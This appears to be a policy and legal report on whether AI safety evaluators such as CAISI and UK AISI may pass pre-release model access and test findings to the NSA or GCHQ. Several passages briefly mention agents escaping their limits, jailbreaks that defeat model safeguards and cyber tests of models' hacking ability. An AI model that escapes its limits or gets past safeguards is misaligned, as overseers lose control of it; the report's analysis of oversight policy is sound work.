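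The order leaves some of the NSA's powers unclear. Under the first sentence of section 3(a), the three agencies must determine the threshold at which a model "should be designated" as covered. The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Defense One takes this to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold, but it could also mean that the director sets the threshold. The order is also unclear about who decides how much developers may learn about the assessments. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) treats this as the NSA director's decision, although the order assigns the sharing of assessments to the agencies as a group.

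The order also does not name a lead agency for the benchmark. It lists the Treasury secretary first, but a Congressional Research Service briefing identifies the NSA as the lead. The briefing warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and internal attack tests, and that keeping sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

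Participation is voluntary, and Section 3(c) rules out using the section to require a licence or approval before release. The order also calls for confidentiality and limits on use, though under a separate clause the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

### A memorandum to use the models, and an end to publication

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry and make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. It also requires the AI systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable and to operate within the law. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* finds the same combination of faster adoption and new safeguards in both the order and the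 memorandum.

Defense One adds that the directive tells agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, make the models available without delay and buy from several suppliers. Within the same week, the NSA therefore received instructions both to evaluate the most capable models and to obtain them.

NSPM-11 also asks the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI, alongside the defence and energy secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information and joint testing. The aim is to keep foreign spies out, which developers also want. But to protect a data centre, NSA staff may need to learn how the company has built and guarded it, and evaluators sometimes see the same kind of internal detail.

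The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed people, that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing. The evidence that it did stop is stronger. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre was no longer publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The most recent evaluation in the letter from Senator Budd's office is of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and dates from 1 May.

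Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wanted publication to continue as far as possible because published findings help other researchers and show businesses which Chinese models are unsafe. He also praised the NSA's cyber expertise and asked the administration to let the two bodies work together.

Some of CAISI's joint work still reaches the public. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, and reported the results of about 30 leading models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The halt matters most for the centre's own tests of unreleased models, because outsiders cannot find out what the government has learned from them or which agencies have the results.

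### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It declined to say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, Forlini reported, citing unnamed sources.

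Any information barrier in the new process should appear in the framework. Under the order, the framework is supposed to set the rules on confidentiality, insider risk, use and disclosure for the period when the government has a model. If those rules barred the NSA from using a model for intelligence collection during that period, participating companies might know, but the public would not.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) repeats details from an Axios report based on three unnamed sources. The government's review takes place in secure environments, and multiple administration officials are cleared to access the models. The framework limits employees' use of their own company's new model during the 30-day review. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt, which Defense One also reported. One source told Axios before the deadline that OpenAI and Anthropic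 had argued for covering both open and closed models.

The Blaze does not say which agencies those officials work for, so they may or may not include NSA staff. The points it relays do not cover logging, so they do not show whether a developer could later check what an official had asked its model to do.

The Blaze calls the framework classified, but a White House official suggested otherwise to Axios, saying the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. The order classifies the benchmarking process but has no provision for classifying the framework. On this evidence, the administration has chosen to keep the framework private even though the order does not require it.

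Critics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, feared that the system would be more arbitrary than Biden's. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary only in name.

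In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts the case for reviewing models before release and for keeping the tests secret. She points to export controls, for which the government spent decades publishing the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered a review while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could similarly publish a rough measure of cyber capability so that developers would know when to expect a review. Developers would also need to see the rules on access to know which agencies could use a model once they had submitted it.

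Reviews began before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google said it had provided 3.5 Flash Cyber before release, according to Forlini. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process productive, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman also stressed the importance of working with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", which suggests that OpenAI still values the civilian evaluators. In the remarks CBS News quotes, he did not say who had tested Astra. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results or confirm that a review took place.

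The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a participating company might be unable to share its models with UK AISI.

### The NSA as tester and user

In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, asked for access to "all the models", which shows that the agency responsible for designating models is also seeking to use them widely. Defense One noted that his remarks did not confirm that the pre-release programme was fully running or that companies had begun supplying models through it. Kosiba said humans would keep checking that the NSA's use of AI complied with surveillance law and its own rules.

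Combining these jobs can help the NSA write more realistic tests for the next model, because staff who use a model on real networks learn what it can do. Most arguments about the combination concern who should lead the evaluations, but the order also gives an agency that wants models early a reason to favour a low threshold for designating them, since designation opens the way to early access. The threshold is secret, so outsiders could not easily notice if it were low. Developers can still refuse to take part, which weakens the incentive, and there is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on it.

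The NSA's reported trial of Mythos is the best-known example of the agency using a model. According to Defense One, the NSA had obtained exceptions to Anthropic's usual restrictions while its parent department was still in a legal dispute with the company over them. Testing how well the model finds weaknesses in foreign networks is close to intelligence work, but the officials' account in The New York Times does not establish that the NSA used it to break into any of them.

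Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits on it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Export controls had led Anthropic to cut off its users that month. The loss suggests that those parts of the NSA depended on Anthropic for access, because the company could not have switched off a copy they were running themselves after a safety test. Other parts of the agency may have had a different arrangement.

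### The Super Intelligence Force

Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* reported on 4 October 2026 that Trump had put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI policy. Clayton had become Director of National Intelligence on 3 August. The director heads the US intelligence community and coordinates its agencies, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Trump gave Clayton the task force five months after the dispute over whether to put model testing under the director's office.

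The force has three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, so its report should come in early 2027.

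At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of AI models. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Clayton said afterwards that the force had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the companies' September safety commitments and for a dialogue with the leading developers. The protocol gives a group chaired by the intelligence director a direct channel to the developers. Public accounts mention no power to test models or to obtain them from CAISI, so the force is a much weaker link than the evaluation centre proposed in May.

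It could recommend stronger ones. Its charter proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such reports would help officials respond to attacks, but they could also describe working methods for defeating a safeguard. The published accounts do not say which agency would receive the reports.

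The US government already asks developers to send some of this information to an intelligence agency. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published joint advice containing ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the advice draws partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely. One practice is for developers to send both CAISI and the NSA's centre details of incidents in which an AI agent escapes its limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practice also covers near misses, which National Law Review explains as events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

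This link is formal and public. The NSA gets the report directly from the developer, so the question of what CAISI may pass on does not arise. The request is narrower than a request for access to a model, and a company can decline it or leave out technical details. But an incident report can contain useful information, such as how an agent got through a company's network controls.

The Justice Department has since created its own AI task force, which includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Its October memorandum covers investigations, prosecutions and legal policy, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The FBI's link to the group could matter if a test uncovered a crime, but the task force's listed duties do not include evaluating models.

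CAISI entered this period in a weak position. In April 2026, its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November, the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently arranged for the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, which the report does not identify. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closer ties could bring it more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

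## What does US law let an evaluator pass to intelligence agencies?

US law mostly protects a developer's secrets from the public, not from other parts of the government. No statute plainly forbids or requires CAISI to pass its test results to the NSA. Congress could have settled the matter in a founding law, but it has never formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Census Bureau, by contrast, has a statute that closes its records to other agencies. What CAISI may share depends on general laws about business secrets, older rules about what departments must give the intelligence director, and the terms of each developer's agreement.

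### Laws that protect business information

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. It covers trade secrets, processes and operations, among other things. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The act applies to a CAISI tester and to an NSA specialist on loan, since both are federal employees. It mostly does not cover contractors, whose confidentiality duties come from their contracts.

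It is less clear whether telling another agency counts as disclosure. The act forbids making the information known "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law", with no exception for officials elsewhere in government. On a narrower reading, an official discloses a secret only when it leaves the government. Another statute, 44 U.S.C. 3510, gives this reading some support. It lets agencies share information they gathered through formal surveys and forms, unless another law forbids it, and extends the penalties for unlawful disclosure to the receiving agency's staff. Congress evidently expected agencies to share business information and wanted the recipients to be bound by the same duty of secrecy.

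Even on the broader reading, an official may share whatever another law authorises. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can provide that authority only if it has the force of law and rests on a grant of power from Congress. An informal understanding between CAISI and the NSA would probably fail that test. The Court also held that companies cannot sue under the act itself. They can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose, but only if they learn of it, and a transfer between two agencies may leave no public record.

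The Freedom of Information Act does not stop an evaluator from sharing a developer's information with an intelligence agency. The act lets members of the public request government records, and exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside government. Federal agencies cannot make requests under the act, so the exemption does not apply to a request from the NSA to CAISI. Even where the exemption applies, it permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to.

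A developer gets firmer protection if it works with CAISI under a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a company and a federal laboratory. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the government may not disclose confidential commercial information that the company provides under such an agreement, and the rule has no exception for disclosures that other laws authorise. But the rule borrows its definition of confidential information from exemption 4, which suggests that Congress was thinking of public release. If the joint research produces information that would have been confidential had it come from the company, the laboratory's director "may" protect it for up to five years. Protection would therefore be automatic for a developer's internal documents but discretionary for the testers' notes on how they broke its safeguards. A plain memorandum of understanding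 would provide neither protection.

These laws are weakest at protecting the findings that an intelligence agency might want most. Suppose CAISI's testers use a model to find an unknown flaw in a web browser. The flaw is not the AI developer's trade secret, and the browser's maker did not give it to the government. The developer could claim that the prompts and the model's performance are confidential, but it would struggle to claim the same about the flaw. The main rule on what the government does with the flaw is then the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which starts only after an agency has learned of the flaw.

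### What departments owe the intelligence director

Two rules favor sharing. Under 50 U.S.C. 3024(b), the Director of National Intelligence has access to all national intelligence that any federal department collects, unless the president directs otherwise or another law provides otherwise. National intelligence includes information from any source about threats to the United States, weapons of mass destruction or any other matter bearing on national security, provided that the matter concerns more than one agency.

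The information must still be intelligence, and a safety test of an American company's model does not obviously produce any. CAISI's studies of Chinese models fit the definition better, because foreign intelligence includes information about the capabilities of foreign organisations. The director therefore has a good claim to CAISI's unpublished work on DeepSeek and a weaker one to its work on OpenAI.

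Executive Order 12333, which has governed US intelligence since 1981, closes much of that gap. Section 1.5, as President Bush amended it in 2008, requires the heads of all departments, including the commerce secretary, to give the director access to "all information and intelligence relevant to the national security". A report on how well an American model hacks is clearly information relevant to national security, even if nobody would call it intelligence. As the current director, Jay Clayton has a legal basis for requesting such a report, and his leadership of the Super Intelligence Force gives him a practical reason to do so.

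The duty has limits. The department has to give the director access, but it doesn't have to forward every report or give the NSA direct access. The NSA may still get the information through the director, whose job includes making intelligence available across the agencies. Section 1.5 also exempts information excluded by law, by the president, or by the attorney general acting at the president's direction.

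That exception makes the rules circular. The Trade Secrets Act allows a disclosure that other law authorises, and section 1.5 requires access unless other law excludes it. A CAISI lawyer could therefore cite the order as authority to share a developer's documents, or cite the act as grounds to refuse. Neither argument is frivolous, and there is no known court ruling on AI evaluations. In practice, the executive branch's lawyers would decide.

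The president could limit the director's access to evaluation data without Congress. Both the statute and the order let the president direct otherwise, so a single sentence from the president could bar that access, or at least allow it only for safety purposes. Executive Order 14409 has no such sentence. Under its section 5(a), nothing in it impairs the authority that the law grants to an agency or its head, so the director's statutory access is unchanged.

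### What the intelligence agencies may do with it

Order 12333 also bars intelligence agencies from collecting, keeping or passing on information about US persons unless it falls into one of the order's categories and the agencies follow procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term "US persons" covers American citizens, permanent residents, and any company incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic are US persons, but a French developer is not.

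One category is information that the agency collects with the consent of the person concerned. A developer that hands over a model under a voluntary programme has agreed to some uses of it, but not necessarily to intelligence use. If its agreement permits only safety testing, it can argue that it consented to nothing else. That argument is much weaker if the agreement permits use "by the Federal Government" without stating a purpose. Another category is foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence, and the order expressly includes such information about corporations. Evidence that a foreign spy had joined a developer's staff would qualify without anyone's consent.

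The Defense Department's 2016 manual, DoDM 5240.01, applies these rules to the NSA and the department's other intelligence bodies. Under the manual, an agency has "collected" information once it receives it, even if someone volunteered it, so a developer's documents would come under the rules as soon as CAISI emailed them to an NSA intelligence analyst. But a mere mention of a product by its brand or maker, such as a Ford Mustang or a Boeing 737, does not count as information about a US person. A table of Claude's hacking scores may count as such a mention, while a memo on Anthropic's network defences is plainly about the company.

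The manual also provides a partial basis for an information barrier. Under its rules, an agency does not collect information that it only holds for another agency and cannot access for intelligence purposes. CAISI could therefore store classified test data on the NSA's computers without the NSA having collected it, as long as the NSA's analysts could not access it. The manual allows this arrangement but does not require it.

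Section 2.6 of Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to provide technical knowledge, equipment and expert personnel to other departments. The lending agency's general counsel must approve each loan of personnel. The section does not cover how these experts should handle a developer's secrets after they return to their agency.

These rules all govern information, so they fit borrowed access badly. An NSA officer who runs an unreleased model against a foreign ministry's network is not collecting information about the model's developer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, exempts the lawfully authorised activities of US intelligence agencies, so a developer whose servers the officer used without permission would have to rely on its agreement.

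Foreign developers get a different, narrow protection. Executive Order 14086, which President Biden issued in October 2022 to reassure Europeans about data transfers, bars the collection of foreign commercial information or trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allows such collection to protect national security. The order covers only signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications. A French company that voluntarily gives its model to CAISI has not had anything intercepted, and an official could easily describe an interest in the model's hacking ability as a matter of national security. The bar would matter if someone at the NSA passed the company's training methods to an American rival. Even then, the order's complaints procedure is for individuals whose personal data the agencies have handled, not for companies that have lost trade secrets.

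### The confidentiality clause in Executive Order 14409

The rules above govern transfers from an evaluator to a separate intelligence agency. Under the new federal process, the two may not be separate, because the NSA's director designates the covered models. If NSA staff also test a model, there is no transfer between agencies. The question is then who inside the NSA may use the access to the model, and for what purpose.

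Section 3(b)(ii) is the part of the White House order that might answer this question. It makes the government's access to covered models conditional on "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property protection, use and nondisclosure. Only the word "use" could support purpose limitation. A nondisclosure requirement would not stop an agency from exploiting information it already has, and "confidentiality" might mean only keeping information from the public.

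But the clause's purpose limitation does not specify a purpose. It leaves the details to the framework, which the NSA was to help design, including the limits on its own use. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how strict those limits are.

The clause also has a gap. It applies when a developer gives the government access to a model that is already "covered". An earlier paragraph, 3(b)(i), lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development will be covered, but sets no conditions on confidentiality or use for that stage. Officials may need test results, technical details or the model itself to decide. If the model falls below the threshold, it may never reach the stage at which the order calls for protection. The framework could fill this gap, and a careful developer would check whether it does.

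The 30-day cap on early access also does not substitute for a limit on use, because it does not require officials to delete their logs when the period ends.

Enforcement is almost entirely internal. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. Such clauses are standard in executive orders, so this one is not evidence of the administration's intentions. But it means that a developer that caught the NSA using its model for an operation could not sue for a breach of section 3(b)(ii). The president or the defence secretary could discipline the people responsible, an inspector general could investigate, and Congress could hold hearings or cut funds. They would first have to learn of the breach, most likely from a whistleblower or the developer's logs.

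### What a contract could add

A developer can still gain rights through a contract, because section 5(c) only prevents the order itself from creating rights. It does not cancel rights that a company has under a contract, a statute or the Constitution. A developer could ask for an agreement that permits only safety testing, names the offices whose staff may take part, and requires the developer's written consent before anything goes to another agency. The agreement could cover logs and findings as well as the model, and bind any later recipient to the same terms. If the model is on the developer's own servers, the agreement could also let the developer keep records of every session.

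Courts have given such promises legal force before. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had broken a cooperative research agreement by disclosing a company's confidential information to its competitors. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned health and safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, and that the government's breach of an explicit guarantee of confidentiality and limits on use could be a taking that required compensation. The company had no such claim for the years when it lacked that guarantee. A developer should therefore get the limit on use in writing before it hands anything over.

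Both cases also show that a contract can do little once the government has the information. The usual remedy for a broken government contract is money, which does not restore a secret or undo an operation. *Spectrum* involved a disclosure to rival companies, and such disclosures tend to come to light. But if an intelligence agency misused a model, the developer might never find out, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court. CAISI also cannot use a contract to escape a statutory duty. If the law did require the commerce secretary to give the intelligence director access, CAISI might have to provide it and leave the developer to claim damages.

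### A law that limits use

Congress has written a purpose limitation for a similar problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to report cyber threats to the government and protects them from liability when they follow its rules. The Act lets intelligence agencies receive the reports but restricts what anyone may do with them. Recipients include the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent department.

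Federal agencies may keep, share and use the reports "solely" for purposes the act lists. These include protecting information systems, identifying a threat or a security vulnerability, responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, protecting children from serious threats, and prosecuting certain crimes, such as hacking, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The list does not include general foreign intelligence. The act also bars governments from using the reports to regulate a company's lawful activities, and it requires inspectors general to report to Congress every two years on the sharing.

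This is closer to what a developer needs than anything in Executive Order 14409. A company that reported a way past its model's safeguards could argue that the NSA may use the report to repair systems but not to attack a foreign user of the same model. However, the act lets an agency use a report to identify a vulnerability, and it does not specify what happens if the analyst later recalls that vulnerability for another purpose. It also protects only information about threats and defences, so it would cover some of an evaluation's findings but not an account that gives access to an unreleased model.

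The act may no longer be in force. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, the expiry date Congress had set. Congress revived it in November 2025 until the end of January 2026, and a later funding law extended it to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has extended it again, companies now share information without its protections. The limits on use still apply to reports the government received while the act was in force, because the expiry clause preserves those limits. A House draft bill of June 2026 would, among other things, renew the act, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

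The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 has no expiry date. It covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company volunteers to the Department of Homeland Security and expressly marks for protection. Without the company's written consent, officials can use the information only for purposes listed in the Act, criminal investigations and some disclosures to Congress. The listed purposes include any "other informational purpose", a vague phrase that weakens the limit. A company that reports a flaw in a power grid's software might use this law, but it was not designed for tests of AI models.

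### Three bills in Congress

The House draft that would have renewed the 2015 act would also have established CAISI in law. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposes limits on the disclosure and use of information that developers share with CAISI. The public could not obtain the information under the Freedom of Information Act, CAISI could not publish it without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity concerned. These limits would ease developers' fear that a frank answer in a safety test will lead to a penalty.

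The clause does not restrict sharing between agencies, and its ban on regulatory use would not stop an intelligence agency from using the information, because intelligence agencies do not regulate anyone. Another provision of the draft would require CAISI's director to consult members of the intelligence community when developing evaluation methods and conducting evaluations, although its cross-reference points to the paragraph on technical standards, apparently by mistake. CAISI would have to report to Congress on this consultation each year, and could send its assessments directly to the National Security Council.

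According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, split the draft into 11 bills instead of filing it as one, and over the summer the House Science Committee approved those sent to it. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. It is unclear which bill, if any, contains the rule on CAISI's records.

The provisions on catastrophic risk became a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) would have private organisations, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, assess the largest developers. The government would mostly receive reports instead of models, so an intelligence agency would have less to borrow. But the reports could be revealing. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers would send the under secretary a summary of the risks from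 their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Under section 4(g)(3), the under secretary would have to limit access to the incident and risk reports to "only personnel with a specific need to know". The Great American AI Act draft also restricted who could see such reports. This limit might keep the reports from an intelligence analyst, but it is weak because the bill does not confine access to the Commerce Department's own staff or say what they must need the information for. An NSA analyst studying the same incident might qualify. A separate rule for the assessors' reports would let the under secretary and the attorney general see unredacted copies on request, and would exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act. Neither rule mentions intelligence agencies.

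Obernolte's bill would let a developer require the private auditors who check its compliance to read documents on its premises, and bar them from taking notes or copies. The developer could not impose these limits on officials who asked for the same material.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House received the bill on 23 July and referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also create an Office of AI Security within the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according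 to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The full text of the revised version was still unpublished at the end of November, so the need-to-know rule may have changed.

The Senate bill would instead send models directly to the NSA. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the agency's AI Security Center access to every frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to comply would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide the access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

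The bill would make the voluntary arrangement under Executive Order 14409 mandatory and could give the NSA its own working copy of a model, which no publicly known contract does. The section that creates this duty does not limit what the NSA may do with the model. It does not require the agency to delete the weights after 21 days or keep them from its intelligence staff. The bill would also open the NSA's test environment to other federal agencies that pay their share of the cost, and it does not exclude intelligence agencies. Some of this has a good defensive purpose, since operators of power grids and hospitals could test their systems against a new model before criminals had it.

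Warner places a strict purpose limitation on companies but not on the NSA. In a pilot programme, the NSA would share intelligence with developers about foreign threats to their supply chains. Developers could use it "solely" to detect, prevent or reduce those threats, could not disclose it without permission, and would be subject to rules on audits. Another clause protects threat information that companies send to the government from public release. Neither provision covers the models that companies would have to hand over. The same wording could be adapted to bind the NSA, which suggests that the omission is due to policy rather than legal difficulty.

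One part of the bill would help developers. The agencies in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would have 90 days to report on whether the process can handle weaknesses in AI systems themselves, including ways to get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). If they found that it cannot and that these weaknesses merit review in the public interest, they would have another 30 days to set up a procedure for them. This could close the gap that may now exempt jailbreaks from the process.

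The text on Warner's website leaves the bill's number and committee blank, and the bill's current status is unclear. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. That improves the prospects of Trahan's revisions and Warner's bill, since both sponsors are Democrats.

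## How do the United Kingdom, the European Union and others draw the line?

In the United Kingdom, section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to an intelligence agency for the agency's functions without breaking a promise of confidentiality. American law leaves this point open. The European Union protects developers' information more firmly, but national security is the responsibility of its member states alone.

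### From a science department to the Cabinet Office

The British government set up its institute in November 2023 within a civilian department. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes the institute as a research body that is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release models.

In July 2026 the UK government announced that it would break up the department and move UK AISI to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*). UK AISI's *About* page still lists the department as its host.

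The Cabinet Office is also civilian, but it has long housed the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which turns the agencies' reports into assessments for ministers. The organisation's analysts could now read a UK AISI report without it leaving the department. The government's stated aim for the move was to speed up the use of AI across the civil service, and there is no sign that the purpose was to give these analysts easier access. The government also put a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government to pursue growth and public sector reform. Jade Leung, the institute's vice-chair, also advises that taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

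### How deep the voluntary access goes

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only new legislation could change that. The institute works through voluntary agreements, such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Such memoranda are usually not legally binding. The institute says its collaborations with developers give it "privileged access to their development approaches", so it learns about the companies as well as their models.

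UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, according to a letter from the institute's director to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute also ran cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It found continued improvement in capture-the-flag challenges (hacking exercises with a hidden target) and significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

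If a developer switches off its filters for such a test, GCHQ's hackers could find the testers' account useful. A simulation limits what the test itself reveals, because it contains no real organisation's secrets. Tests of safeguards reveal more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through its evaluations of unreleased models.

The access is also easy to lose. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to the letter quoted by ITPro. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that on 12 October the AI minister,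 Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

An institute in this position has a strong reason to reassure developers about GCHQ, even though GCHQ's expertise is part of what the institute can offer them.

### Published links with GCHQ

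UK AISI's links with the intelligence agencies are old and mostly public. In May 2024, it named GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, as a member of its External Advisory Board. In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced closer work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also lists the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Home Office and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership that includes GCHQ.

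UK AISI and the NCSC have since published joint advice on using AI for cyber defence. In October 2026 ministers asked them to work with the culture and digital department on ways to contain AI agents that cause harm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government also plans to amend its cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. American agencies have asked developers to report these voluntarily.

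All of this shows institutional contact and shared expertise. It does not show that GCHQ has used a developer's model or read its documents.

The movement of staff is harder to assess. UK AISI's policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the national security community. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, joined the institute in autumn 2025 and became its interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that UK AISI had confirmed the appointment, and his official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, lists both posts. *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* (Hersey, 2025) dates the news to 24 October.

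Beaumont left in August 2026 to return to a previous position at GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). So for most of a year, a career intelligence official led the body that tested American companies' unreleased models.

There is no evidence that Beaumont took a developer's secrets with him or misused his position. His experience probably helped the institute write better cyber tests. But a director learns which safeguards failed and what each company plans to release, and would still know this in the next job. Britain's business appointment rules can make departing officials wait before they take outside work, but they do not cover moves within government. If Beaumont had wanted to tell GCHQ colleagues what he had learned, the 2008 Act would have allowed it, as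 long as the information served one of GCHQ's functions.

### Section 19, step by step

Suppose a UK AISI tester finds a prompt that defeats an American model's safeguards. The institute has promised the developer in writing to tell no one else. The tester wants advice on how serious the problem is and sends the prompt to the NCSC.

Section 19(1) lets "a person" disclose information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for any of that service's functions. The wording covers a civil servant, a contractor or a private citizen, and the information need not concern a crime or a threat. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, whose functions include advising on the protection of information.

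The written promise does not change this. Under section 19(6), the disclosure does not breach any duty of confidence owed by the person making it, or "any other restriction on the disclosure of information (however imposed)", which includes restrictions imposed by contract. The explanatory notes to the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* confirm that a person may give the information despite any duty of confidentiality.

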